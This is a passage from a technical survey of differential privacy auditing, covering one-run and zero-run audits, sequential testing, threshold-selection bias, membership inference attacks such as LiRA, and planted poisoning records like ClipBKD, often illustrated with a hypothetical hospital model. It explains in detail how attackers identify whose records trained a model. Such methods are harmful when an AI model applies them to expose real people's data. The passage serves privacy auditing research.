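### What a single run cannot reveal

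A one-run audit misses some leaks even when δ = 0 and the auditor has unlimited canaries and the best possible attack. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) works out exactly when this happens. Auditing with repeated runs avoids this problem because, on the right pair of datasets, its lower bound approaches the true ε as the number of runs grows.

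One run is enough for local randomised response, which randomises each person's answer to the yes/no question described above separately, with the same probability of a false answer. Each canary therefore provides a new sample of the worst-case leakage, as a new training run would. The bound approaches the true ε as the number of canaries grows.

Keinan and colleagues contrast this with three algorithms whose ε is infinite, which means they have no privacy in the formal sense. One of them, Name-and-Shame, picks one person at random and publishes that person's record. If a hospital did this, the auditor would know for certain that one canary was included but learn nothing about the thousands of others. One correct guess proves nothing, because a coin toss would be right half the time, and any further guesses would be random.

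All-or-Nothing publishes the entire dataset with some probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. With p = 1%, an auditor who runs it once has a 99% chance of seeing nothing, and on average he guesses 50.5% of the coins correctly. Keinan and colleagues acknowledge that any audit with only a few runs would have the same problem.

The remaining algorithm, XOR, outputs whether a sum of yes/no answers is odd or even. Suppose the hospital published whether its number of HIV patients was odd. Someone who knew every other patient's diagnosis could work out the last one with certainty, and DP is meant to protect against such a person. In a one-run audit, however, all the coins are random, so the auditor doesn't know which other canaries were included. He therefore learns nothing about any one canary from the output, and his guesses are right half the time.

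According to a theorem by Keinan and colleagues, a one-run audit can reach the true ε only if the algorithm shows its worst-case leakage often enough, and in a form that the auditor can separate for each record. Separation is difficult in DP-SGD because every step adds up the gradients of many records, so one canary's contribution acts as noise for the others. Keinan and colleagues call this interference and regard it as a major obstacle to auditing DP-SGD in one run. Steinke and colleagues reduced it by using artificial gradients, with each canary changing a different parameter. Canaries that look like real records are harder to separate. In a 2025 survey, Annamalai and colleagues judged that audits could be both efficient and tight for simple algorithms, but that this was still far off for DP-SGD.

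### Auditing a model after its release

Even one training run requires the developer's cooperation. A regulator examining a hospital's released model cannot randomly choose which patients' records were used to train it. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for this situation. The auditor runs a membership inference attack on some records that he knows were in the training data and some that he knows were not.

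The groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Cebere and colleagues imagine an auditor whose known members are books from before 2020 and whose known non-members are books from after 2023. He could tell them apart by vocabulary and topic without looking at the model. Even if the model were a constant that ignored its training data, and so had ε = 0, a naive auditor would conclude that it leaked. The hospital's regulator would have the same problem if his members were patients from 2019 and his non-members were patients from 2024, since treatments and diagnostic codes change.

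The correction uses a propensity score, a tool from causal inference, which here is the probability that a record is a member given only its contents. If a record's propensity is 90%, the auditor can be right about it 90% of the time without using the model. By Bayes' rule, a model with ε = 1 could raise that to at most 96%, so a correct guess about this record is weak evidence of leakage. For a record with a propensity of 50%, the argument is the same as in the one-run audit.

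Cebere and colleagues offer two ways to use these scores. The first treats the difference between the groups as a leaky algorithm that runs before the real one, and subtracts its leakage from the total. The resulting bound tends to be needlessly low when the groups differ greatly. The second adjusts the guess for each record separately and usually gives a higher bound. Both assume that the records are independent draws and that the auditor can estimate the propensities well. To account for estimation errors, the auditor repeats the estimation on resampled data and can also apply a test that rejects unsuitable propensity models.

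The team tried the audit on a simple noisy sum, on CIFAR-10 classifiers, and on the small version of the language model GPT-2, trained on Wikipedia articles. The non-members were synthetic images for the classifiers and generated text for GPT-2. Uncorrected audits could report more leakage than there was. The corrected bounds remained valid and were above zero for the image and text models, provided that members and non-members overlapped enough. If the developer has kept a randomly chosen test set, the two groups don't differ systematically, and the auditor can use the one-run calculation without correction.

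A randomised audit is valid because the auditor chose at random which examples to include in training. The validity of a zero-run audit depends on the accuracy of the propensity model. If members and non-members differ in a way that the attack detects but the propensity model misses, that difference would be indistinguishable from leakage.

### Stopping early

A tester who can retrain the model must decide how many times to do so. The right number depends on how much the algorithm leaks, which the test is meant to measure. Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* that auditors, to be safe, often use 100 or even 1,000 times as many samples as they need.

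Checking the evidence after every new model and stopping as soon as it looks conclusive makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. Kutta and colleagues simulated a case with nothing to find, running a test with a 5% error rate after every observation. After 200 observations, the test had raised a false alarm in about 24% of the simulations. If testing continued forever, a false alarm would be certain.

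Their auditor instead tracks a single running statistic and stops when it crosses a boundary. They chose the boundary so that, if the algorithm satisfies the claimed trade-off curve, the chance of ever crossing it stays at the level the tester sets. They proved that the number of samples needed to detect a violation is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible. The tester must choose the pair of datasets in advance, and the method doesn't help find a pair that would reveal a violation.

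On faulty versions of simple noise-adding algorithms with a small ε, it needed roughly 10% to 25% as many samples as an earlier sequential auditor. Kutta and colleagues warn against reading this as a general advantage, since the two methods test different kinds of claims. Sequential testing can also save work within a single training run, where the auditor can score canaries one at a time and stop when he has enough evidence. The savings are greatest for badly broken algorithms. For a correct algorithm, the evidence usually never crosses the boundary, so the auditor continues until his budget runs out.

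### Selection bias

Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores is a similar mistake to stopping at a convenient moment, and it is common. Dorseuil and colleagues found that several well-known audits had tried many thresholds or numbers of guesses and reported the highest resulting bound. The software library *PrivacyGuard* (2025) presents this as normal practice. Its demonstration on synthetic data plots ε for each number of guesses and takes the maximum, 5.356. Some earlier teams had acknowledged the problem; Steinke and colleagues, for example, noted that their choice reduced the confidence of their results.

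Nobody had noticed the consequences, because most bounds were so far below the proved ε that an inflated one still looked plausible. To measure the effect, Dorseuil and colleagues simulated a Gaussian algorithm with a known μ and audited it 10,000 times in each of several settings. At 95% confidence, the bound should exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits. When they picked the best threshold afterwards, it did so in up to 19.4%. The error rate rose with more data. For μ = 2, it was 1.8% with 100 samples per dataset, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000.

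The tester can avoid this mistake in several standard ways. One is to set aside part of the data to choose the threshold, as Jagielski and colleagues did. Another is to list the candidate thresholds in advance and require higher confidence at each, dividing the permitted probability of error by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, this lowers the largest lower bound on ε that 500 perfect results per dataset can support from 4.54 to 3.91. The tester can also use an inequality that covers every threshold at once by adding the same margin to every error rate. With 500 models per dataset and 99% confidence, that margin is 7.3 percentage points, which reduces the largest possible bound to 2.54. This inequality requires independent scores, so it can't be used in a one-run audit.

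A variant called K-fold wastes less data. The tester divides the scores into five parts, chooses a threshold on one part and computes a bound on the other four. After repeating this for each part, the tester reports the highest of the five bounds. Each bound is allowed only a fifth of the permitted error. The original method in an audit by Jagielski and colleagues was already valid, and rerunning the audit with K-fold raised its bounds by 16% to 40%.

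The corrections went in the opposite direction for audits that had picked the best result afterwards. The table shows averages from the reruns, all on CIFAR-10 models, where the auditor could observe every training step. Nasr and colleagues had used many runs, while the other audits had each used one.

| Audit | Proved ε = 1: uncorrected | Proved ε = 1: corrected | Proved ε = 8: uncorrected | Proved ε = 8: corrected |
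|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.04 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Steinke and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.36 | 3.57 | 3.1 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.47 | 5.18 | 4.39 |

The drop is larger than the original error because the corrections are too cautious. In the simulations, the corrected bounds exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5% of audits, although 5% would have been acceptable. The true leakage under these attacks may therefore be closer to the uncorrected figures than it appears from the table. Dorseuil and colleagues still regard the uncorrected figures as useful estimates, but not as bounds at the stated confidence.

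The distinction matters most when an audit is meant to catch a violation. If a regulator treats any bound above the claimed ε as proof of a fault, and uses a tight audit with a 19% error rate, it would wrongly accuse almost one honest developer in five. Dorseuil and colleagues recommend K-fold as a default and advise auditors to choose their method before they see any scores, because reporting the best of several valid bounds is another form of selection. The same applies to the number of planted copies. Jagielski and colleagues reported the best result from 1, 2, 4 and 8 copies, each at 99% confidence, so the result they chose is guaranteed only 96% confidence.

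## Membership inference on ordinary training data

An audit's lower bound on ε is only as good as the attack behind it. A tester who invents records can choose ones that will strongly affect the model, but someone attacking a hospital's model has to work with the records of real patients, most of whom resemble many others in the data. Early attacks on ordinary records applied the same rule to every record, while the strongest attacks now run a separate statistical test for each one.

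### From one rule to a test for each record

Yeom and colleagues proposed the simplest attack, which uses the model's loss, a measure of how far its prediction for a record is from the correct answer. Training reduces the loss on the training records, so the attacker says "in" if the loss on the target record is below a threshold. A common threshold is the average loss on the training data, which developers often publish. The attacker needs that average, the patient's full record with the correct answer, and one query to the model.

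A cruder version shows why this works. The attacker says "in" whenever the model diagnoses the patient correctly. If the model correctly diagnoses 95% of its training patients and 80% of new ones, his true positive rate is 95%, his false positive rate is 80%, and his advantage is the difference, 0.15. Yeom and colleagues proved that this attack's average advantage equals the model's accuracy on training records minus its accuracy on new ones.

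A model with a small accuracy gap can still reveal whether a person's record was in its training data. Yeom and colleagues wrote a training program that secretly adds artificial records, each computed from a real one with a secret key. Anyone with the key can recompute the artificial records for a given person and check whether the model has learned them. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the accuracy gap never exceeded about 5 percentage points, yet an attacker with the key reached an advantage of at least 0.9 once the network was large enough.

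In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues train a classifier to tell members from non-members by a model's confidence scores. Their attacker collects data similar to the hospital's and trains several "shadow models" of the same type as the target. He knows which records went into each of them, so he can train the classifier on their scores and then apply it to the scores from the hospital's model. This takes more computing and more knowledge than the loss attack, and the benefit varies. On CIFAR-10, Yeom and colleagues found that 69% of the loss attack's "in" guesses were right, against 72–74% for shadow models. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes of image, the figures were 87% for the loss attack and over 99% for shadow models.

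Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, used shadow models differently, in what they call the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of his data, so that half of them include the target record and half do not. For each model he notes the probability p that it gives to the record's correct answer, and converts it to a score, s = ln(p/(1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a normal distribution, which the raw probabilities do not. He fits one normal curve to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from models that did not. Finally, he queries the hospital's model and compares how well the two curves explain its score:

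Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²),

where N is the height of the normal curve with the given mean and variance. He says "in" if Λ exceeds a threshold high enough to keep false positives rare.

Suppose the target is a patient with an unusual disease. Shadow models give her record an average score of 0 when they haven't trained on it and 3 when they have, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The hospital's model gives her a score of 2.5, which means it is 92% confident of her diagnosis. Λ is e³, or about 20, which is strong evidence that her record was in the training data. A typical patient might have an average score of 5 without training and 5.2 with it, again with a standard deviation of 1. The hospital's model gives him 5.3, or 99.5% confidence, but Λ is only 1.04 because training on his record barely changes its score. The loss attack would still rate him as more likely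 than her to have been in the training data, because his loss is lower.

LiRA needs the model's confidence scores, data like the hospital's and a fair idea of how the hospital trained its model. The data and training method need not match exactly. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack worked just as well when the attacker's data did not overlap with the target's, but less well when it came from a different source. Attacking one standard type of network with shadow models of another type reduced the share of members found from 5% to 4%. The attack takes a modest amount of computing for small models. A CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so 256 shadow models take about a day, and the attacker can reuse them for every target record. For a large language model, even a few dozen retrainings would be very expensive.

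### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues tried the loss attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 92% accuracy on new images. On an even mix of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates most likely to be members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, none were. A low loss often just means that an image is easy, whereas a high loss is rare for an image the model has trained on. The attack was good at recognising non-members, but revealing that an image was not in the training data is usually less harmful than revealing that it was.

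False positives matter more when most candidates are non-members. If 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents are in the hospital's data, an attack with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% would flag 600 patients and 39,600 other people. Only 1.5% of the people flagged would be patients. An attack that finds 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, as LiRA did on CIFAR-10, would flag 84 patients and 99 other people. An insurer could do much more harm with the second list, even though it misses most of the patients.

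For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. Their comparison shows how little average accuracy reveals about it:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: average accuracy | CIFAR-10: members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: average accuracy | CIFAR-100: members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
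| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA's average accuracy is about four points higher than the older attacks', but it finds 28 times as many members as the shadow-model classifier. Giving each record its own threshold raised the share of members found from zero to 1.7%. Converting the scores and fitting normal curves to them raised it to 5.6%, and querying the model on flipped and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%. On a small GPT-2 language model trained on Wikipedia text, LiRA found 1.4% of members at the same false positive rate, while the loss attack's average accuracy was no better than random guessing.

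*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard LiRA as the strongest black-box attack at very low false positive rates. It also finds that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss, which a developer can monitor without running an attack. The gap between training and test accuracy is a worse guide to vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues found classifiers with identical gaps, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as another. Loss reflects how confident the model was in its answers, which accuracy ignores. The ratio is an average over all records, so it cannot show which ones are exposed.

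### Early tests of private models

Before LiRA existed, Jayaraman and Evans measured how well the loss threshold and the shadow-model classifier could identify training members of models trained with DP, in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019). They used CIFAR-100 and Purchase-100, a set of shopping records used to classify customers into 100 buying styles. They trained logistic regression models and neural networks with two hidden layers on 10,000 records from each dataset. They varied ε from 0.01 to 1,000, kept δ at 1/100,000, trained each model five times and measured the attacker's advantage on equal numbers of members and non-members.

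They found a huge gap between the proved limit and the measured leakage. They used the loose limit e^ε − 1, which in most of their graphs exceeded the plotted range before any attack had a measurable advantage. The tighter limit from Humphries and colleagues would not have closed the gap, since it is nearly 1 at ε = 10. For logistic regression on CIFAR-100, the loss attack's advantage was only about 0.10 even at ε = 1,000. The neural network overfitted badly and leaked more, with an advantage of 0.40 at the same ε.

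DP explains little of the low figure for logistic regression, because the attack was weak even without it. About 55% of the attack's "in" guesses were right at ε = 1,000, compared with 56% on the same kind of model trained without noise. When Jayaraman and Evans retrained the private model on the same data, the attack flagged about 9,200 of the 20,000 records each time, and 8,673 records were flagged both times. Only 55% of those were members. The attack was mostly responding to some property of the records other than membership, a mistake that LiRA's separate curves are meant to correct.

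The noise substantially reduced leakage from the neural network. An attacker who combined guesses from five private models found 2,386 members, and 82% of the records he labeled as members were correctly labeled. With a single non-private model, he found 7,716 members, and 94% of those labels were correct.

The experiments also showed that the same ε can mean very different protection. Jayaraman and Evans calculated the noise with several accounting methods, and a looser method requires more noise for a given ε. On the CIFAR-100 network at ε = 1,000, the shadow-model attack had an advantage of 0.277 when they used Rényi accounting. The advantage was 0.034 when they added up the leakage of all the steps, but that network, which had more noise, failed to learn anything useful.

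In these experiments, the non-private CIFAR-100 network classified only 16.8% of new images correctly. Private training with Rényi accounting at ε = 100 reduced that accuracy by about a quarter, and no method fully recovered the loss even at ε = 1,000. Logistic regression roughly matched its non-private accuracy from ε = 50. Jayaraman and Evans concluded that no setting gave both a meaningful guarantee and a useful model. Their models were small and trained from scratch on little data, and later refinements of DP-SGD lose less accuracy. They also warned that stronger attacks might exist, and later work found some.

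### Strong attacks on DP-SGD

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA, which finds far more members than its predecessors, on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with DP-SGD. It mostly failed, even at noise levels where the proved ε is very large. Clipping the gradients without adding noise, which gives no formal guarantee, weakened the attack considerably. With a high clipping cap, a very small amount of noise reduced it to chance. At a cap of 5, noise with σ = 0.2 lowered the model's accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.1%.

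One reason may be that the guarantee also covers an attacker who knows every other record. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) proposes a notion of membership privacy aimed at practical attacks. This notion covers every person in the dataset, whereas the game of Yeom and colleagues covers the average person.

### The few exposed records

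Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, measured how much leakage varies between training images. They used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained without DP on a random half of the images, and calculated LiRA's success separately for each image. Over the whole dataset, the attack identified 4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For the most vulnerable image, the true positive rate was 99.9%. The most exposed images included a boat on land, a bird sitting on a car and people labelled as a truck. Records of patients with a rare disease or a wrongly coded diagnosis may be similarly exposed.

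A successful attack gives a lower bound on ε. If the attack finds 4% of randomly chosen members at 0.1% false positives, then, ignoring δ and sampling error, ε is at least ln 40, or 3.7. This bound holds whatever the reason for the attack's success, and a better attack can only raise it. The same calculation for the single most exposed image gives ln 999, or 6.9. Both bounds are correct, but 3.7 would be a very poor estimate of the leakage, because these models were trained without DP and have no finite ε.

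An attack's average success rate can hide that one person is fully exposed. Aerni and colleagues describe a variant of the Name-and-Shame algorithm that always exposes the same person, by publishing 1 if her record is in the data and 0 if it is not. Over a dataset of n records, the true positive rate of any attack on this algorithm exceeds its false positive rate by at most 1/n, or 0.002 percentage points when n is 50,000. Adding records that the algorithm protects would shrink this difference further, but she would remain just as exposed.

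Aerni and colleagues then re-examined five defences without formal guarantees that developers might prefer to DP-SGD because they preserve accuracy. They tested each on records chosen to resemble the most vulnerable ones, such as mislabelled images, and adapted the attack where a defence interfered with it. The measured true positive rate at 0.1% false positives rose by a factor of between 2 and more than 50.

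One of these defences, HAMP, shows how a failed attack can make a model look more private than it is. It replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones that keep the classes in the same order, which hides evidence of membership from attacks that use the scores but leaves it in the model. LiRA relies on those scores and found only 2.1% of members in a random sample. Aerni and colleagues ignored the scores and checked whether the model correctly labelled 18 flipped and shifted copies of each image, which nearly tripled the share of members found.

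In another defence, data-free knowledge distillation, the developer trains a first model on private data, uses it to produce and label synthetic images, and releases a second model trained only on those images. This defence appeared to be one of the most private of the five when tested on randomly chosen records. On mislabelled images, however, it was the second worst, with the attack finding 72.2% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, because the wrong labels had somehow passed through the synthetic data.

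SELENA is a defence that trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains the released model to imitate them. For each record, it uses only the predictions of models that never saw that record. This provably hides a record from an attacker who queries only that record, but it fails if the data contains a near-copy. Models that did not see the copy may have seen the original, so they pass on what they learned from it. The attack found 13.8% of isolated mislabelled images and 52.7% of those with a duplicate among the test records. The second figure is close to 50% because each duplicate was in the training data only half the time. In hospital data, two similar admissions of the same patient could have the same effect as a duplicate.

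For comparison, Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy without regard to its privacy guarantee. One version reached 91% accuracy with a proved ε above 100 million, and the defences with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as it did. Another reached 88% with ε above 3,000, and HAMP, which leaked the least of the five defences, still leaked ten times as much as this version. When they pushed DP-SGD to about 92% accuracy, it no longer gave reasonable protection either. A model may have to memorise some rare cases to classify similar ones correctly, in which case gaining the last few points of accuracy means less privacy for unusual records.

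The results for DP-SGD also come from failed attacks, so they need the same caution as HAMP's original score. Aerni and colleagues tested one dataset, gave the attacker only the finished model, and knew of no attack designed for DP-SGD that would beat LiRA in that setting. Their experiments are a good reason to prefer DP-SGD to the five alternatives, but they cannot replace the privacy guarantee DP-SGD loses at such values of ε.

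### When members and non-members differ

Humphries and colleagues showed how an attack can sometimes do better than DP seems to allow, even when the algorithm has no fault. Most experiments split one dataset at random into members and non-members. In practice, a hospital trains on its own patients, who differ in many ways from the people outside its data.

Humphries and colleagues tested ordinary loss-threshold and shadow-model attacks on several datasets in which members and non-members came from different sources. In one, the members were heart patients from a single hospital and the non-members came from three hospitals elsewhere. In another, both groups came from the US census of the 1990s, but different researchers had prepared the two datasets. The attacks did clearly better than on randomly mixed data, and in the census case DP-SGD hardly reduced their success. When the researchers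 used a clustering algorithm to make the groups as different as possible, the attacks' advantage came close to 1 for ε of 1 or more, compared with a limit of 0.46 at ε = 1 for randomly mixed data.

An experiment by Humphries and colleagues shows that the attacks can succeed by detecting a difference in gender between members and non-members. The model predicted whether people in a census dataset had high incomes. The researchers deleted the gender column and varied the share of men among the members, while the non-members were half men and half women. With only women in the training data, the attack had about the same advantage at ε = 0.01 as it had against a model trained on balanced data with no privacy at all. The DP limit on the advantage at ε = 0.01 is 0.005. With mostly men in the training data, the advantage could be negative. Women's incomes were easier to predict in this dataset,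 so their records had a lower loss even when the model had trained only on men, and the attack classified them as members.

Suppose the heart model's behaviour reveals that it was trained on patients from Cleveland. An attacker who guesses "in" for every record typical of Cleveland will usually be right. If the hospital had left out one of these patients and trained on everyone else, the model would have been almost the same, and the attacker would still have guessed "in" for her record. The experiment misses such false positives because all of its non-members come from other hospitals. DP limits what her own record adds to the model, but it does not prevent the model from revealing which population it learned from.

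The mathematics fails at one particular step. Let R be the other training records and z the target's record. If a coin decides whether z goes in, R has the same distribution either way, and the DP inequality survives averaging over R:

TPR = Σ Pr[R] · Pr[M(R + z) ∈ S]

≤ Σ Pr[R] · (e^ε · Pr[M(R) ∈ S] + δ)

= e^ε · FPR + δ.

If membership depends on the hospital, the rest of the training data, R, is mostly Cleveland patients when the target record z is a member and mostly other patients when it is not. The attack's true and false positive rates are then averages over different datasets, which may differ in every record. Only group privacy relates the two rates in that case, and its multiplier of up to e^(nε) for n differing records is too loose to be useful for a hospital with many patients.

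Random assignment therefore removes the problem, even if the records are closely related. Two sisters may have similar records, but if separate coin flips decide whether each is included, knowing that one is in the training data doesn't help predict whether the other is. When Humphries and colleagues pooled the members and non-members from each experiment and divided them again at random, they found much lower advantages. On the small heart datasets, the result still slightly exceeded the limit, which they attribute to sampling without replacement. The choice of threshold may also have contributed. If the tester picks the best threshold on the same records used to measure the advantage, purely random scores for 303 members and 617 non-members show an advantage of about 0.04 on average.

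Humphries and colleagues regard the dependent case as more realistic, and it is for an attacker, who doesn't care whether he identified a patient from her own record or from her resemblance to the other patients. The harm to her may be the same. An auditor testing whether the hospital's software satisfies its DP guarantee has to separate these two sources of information, either by assigning records to the training set at random or, for a model that already exists, by correcting statistically for the differences between members and non-members.

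## Poisoning: building the dataset on which leakage shows most

The guarantee of DP covers every dataset, including one in which all the patients but one have blank records. A tester can therefore use an unrealistic dataset to refute a claimed ε, as in the example of the faulty counting program. Leakage is hard to detect with real records, because leaving out a typical patient hardly changes the model. In poisoning, the tester invents records that visibly change the model when they are included.

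### From a planted record to a test

The test has the same form as membership inference. The tester trains many models with the planted record and many without it, then checks each model for a trace of the record, such as an unusually confident prediction for it. The tester converts the counts into a lower bound on ε as before, then divides that bound by k if they planted k copies.

Pradhan and colleagues describe a worst-case pair of datasets for DP-SGD. The target record's gradient always has length C, the maximum that clipping allows. The neighbouring dataset replaces the target with a record whose gradient has the same length but the opposite direction. All other records have zero gradients, so only the noise hides the target. If the target lands in j of the T batches, the gradients add up to +jC on one dataset and −jC on the other, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC√T. The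 tester can calculate how likely each dataset was to produce the observed total. An audit on this pair gives a lower bound on ε that matches the ε proved for replacement.

A model trained on such data would be useless because it would have learned from only one record. Pradhan and colleagues also set the gradients directly, which someone who can only submit records cannot do. On natural data, the tester has to find a record whose effect remains visible among thousands of real gradients.

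### Why clipping defeats ordinary backdoors

Jagielski and colleagues started from an existing kind of poisoning called a backdoor, in which the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and gives them a wrong label. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary images but predicts the wrong label when the pattern appears. Their pattern was a white 5 × 5 pixel square in the top-left corner, and the tester checks whether the model reacts to it.

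Backdoors worked badly against DP-SGD, even without its noise. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, clipping alone kept the lower bound on ε at 0.11 or less, although training without noise does not guarantee any finite ε.

The gradient of a logistic regression model shows why. For a planted record with features x_p and label y_p, the gradient with respect to the model's weights w is

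ℓ′(w · x_p + b, y_p) · x_p,

where b is a constant term in the model and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss, which grows with the model's error on the record. Ordinary poisoning tries to make ℓ′ large. If the attacker doubles it, each record pushes the model twice as hard and he needs half as many. With clipping, a gradient that is already longer than C has the same effect however large the error becomes. But clipping only shortens a gradient and leaves its direction alone, so the tester can still choose the direction.

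### The direction in which the data vary least

Suppose the hospital records each patient's systolic and diastolic blood pressure, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The variance is 1.8 in the direction where both rise together and 0.2 in the direction where one rises as the other falls, so the standard deviation in the second direction is a third as large. A planted patient with very high systolic and very low diastolic pressure shifts the model in a direction where real patients shift it little. A shift of the same size is therefore three times as large relative to the variation in the data.

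Jagielski and colleagues made this precise with the dot product of the planted record's gradient and an ordinary record's gradient. They wanted a planted record for which this product varies as little as possible across the training data. The gradients depend on the model's weights, which change at every step, so they minimised an upper limit that doesn't involve the weights. In logistic regression, ℓ′ never exceeds 1 in size, which gives

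Var[∇ℓ(x_p) · ∇ℓ(x)] ≤ Var[x_p · x],

where x runs over the training records. (This step holds if the features average zero. Otherwise, the variation in ℓ′ can itself add variance.)

The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds the record that makes the right-hand side smallest. It splits the data into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how far the data extend along it. The tester takes the direction with the smallest singular value. He scales the planted record to about the length of a real one, because a blank record, though it would have even less variance, would have no gradient. He labels the planted record with the class that an already trained model considers least likely for it, and inserts k identical copies. To test a finished model, he compares its output for the planted record with its output for a blank one. Jagielski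 and colleagues named the attack ClipBKD, for "clipping-aware backdoor".

DP-SGD adds equally strong noise in every direction, so the tester cannot avoid it this way. The tester only avoids the extra masking by other people's records.

For ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty λ on large weights, the benefit is easy to calculate. One private version fits the model and then adds noise to the finished weights. Suppose the tester plants a record of length 1 along one of the data's principal directions v, labelling it 0.5 in one dataset and −0.5 in the other. Before the noise, the two sets of weights differ by

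v / (λ + s + 1),

where s is the sum of the squared components of the other records along v. With λ = 1, the difference has length 0.5 if the other records don't extend along v at all, and 0.01 if s = 98. The noise is the same in both cases. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, on this algorithm, their attack's lower bound falls short of the proved ε only by a constant factor.

The tester can't always submit the calculated record. Developers of private CIFAR-10 models often retrain only the last layer of a network pretrained on other images. That layer receives features computed by the rest of the network, so the tester needs an image that produces the right features, and there may not be one. Jagielski and colleagues used 10,000 steps of optimisation to search for an image whose features closely matched.

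### What the planted records revealed

Jagielski and colleagues trained logistic regression models and two-layer neural networks, 32 neurons wide, on each of three datasets. These were T-shirts and trousers from Fashion-MNIST, aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, and the shopping records of Purchase-100. They planted 1, 2, 4 or 8 copies and measured the effect by comparing 500 models trained with the copies to 500 trained without them.

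On Purchase-100, with neural networks and a proved ε of 4, the planted records gave a lower bound on ε of 0.46, while membership inference on ordinary records gave 0.04. An attacker guessing between two equally likely datasets could be right at most 51% of the time if the true ε were 0.04, 61% if it were 0.46, and 98% if it were 4.

Across all the datasets and models, the planted records gave bounds 2.5 to 1,500 times as high as membership inference did. On Fashion-MNIST, their bounds were on average 3.84 times as high as those from the white square, and on CIFAR-10 the square never revealed any leakage. Most of the bounds were within a factor of 12.3 of the proved ε, and the closest was within a factor of 6.6.

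The comparison with membership inference somewhat overstates the advantage of planted records. Jagielski and colleagues used the loss attack of Yeom and colleagues, which is much weaker than the later LiRA. Part of the improvement therefore comes from measuring a single record over many trainings instead of averaging over ordinary records. The factor of 1,500 is so large mostly because the weaker attack's result was close to zero.

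The bounds also limit how much future proofs can improve the privacy guarantee. If the true ε is at least 0.46, no proof can show that it is lower, so the thousandfold improvements of earlier years cannot happen again in this setting. *Let's Ask Gauss* places this work at the start of a long line of audits that train repeatedly with DP-SGD on neighbouring datasets.

Modi and colleagues ran the same attack in 2026 at a proved ε of 10, with 200 models for each dataset. They reported 2.93 on CIFAR-10 and 3.46 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the team chose the best threshold afterwards and assumed a Gaussian curve, either of which can inflate the result. They also started every model from the same weights, which can make a large difference.

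### Starting weights and the clipping cap

Neural networks usually start from random weights. Jagielski and colleagues varied the amount of this randomness and the clipping cap C on Fashion-MNIST. Neither affects the proved ε, because the standard proofs hold for any starting weights and DP-SGD scales its noise to the cap. The table gives some of their lower bounds for two-layer networks; "random start" means the usual amount of randomness.

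| Proved ε | Same start, C = 0.5 | Same start, C = 2 | Random start, C = 0.5 | Random start, C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 2.15 | 2.43 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| None (no noise) | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

In the bottom row, clipping is the only protection for the data. When all the models started from the same weights, the attack reached 4.54, the maximum possible with 500 models per dataset. With a random start and a cap of 0.5, the same attack reached only 0.10. A tester who tried only that setting might have thought the model was very private. Accuracy on the training data was 96–98% in every setting, so the tester could not have used it to detect the difference.

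Random starting weights make the finished models vary, which hides the planted record's effect. A smaller cap shortens every training step, so the models stay closer to where they started. That would explain why the cap matters so much with random starts and so little with identical ones. Random starting weights mattered less on Purchase-100, where training was longer and a penalty on large weights gradually removed their influence. The bound there was 4.52 with a random start, a cap of 2 and no noise.

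Relying on this protection would be risky. Someone who knows the starting weights can account for them, and if the hospital fine-tunes a public model, anyone can look up most of those weights.

### Other kinds of model

Least-variance records suit models that learn by gradient steps. In *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022) designed planted records for private versions of logistic regression, naive Bayes and random forests. They looked for the change to one record that would most alter the non-private model, then audited the private model on the datasets with and without that change.

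For logistic regression, they used a formula that estimates how far a record x* with label y* shifts the model's weights:

(y* − ŷ*) · (XᵀWX + λI)⁻¹ · x*.

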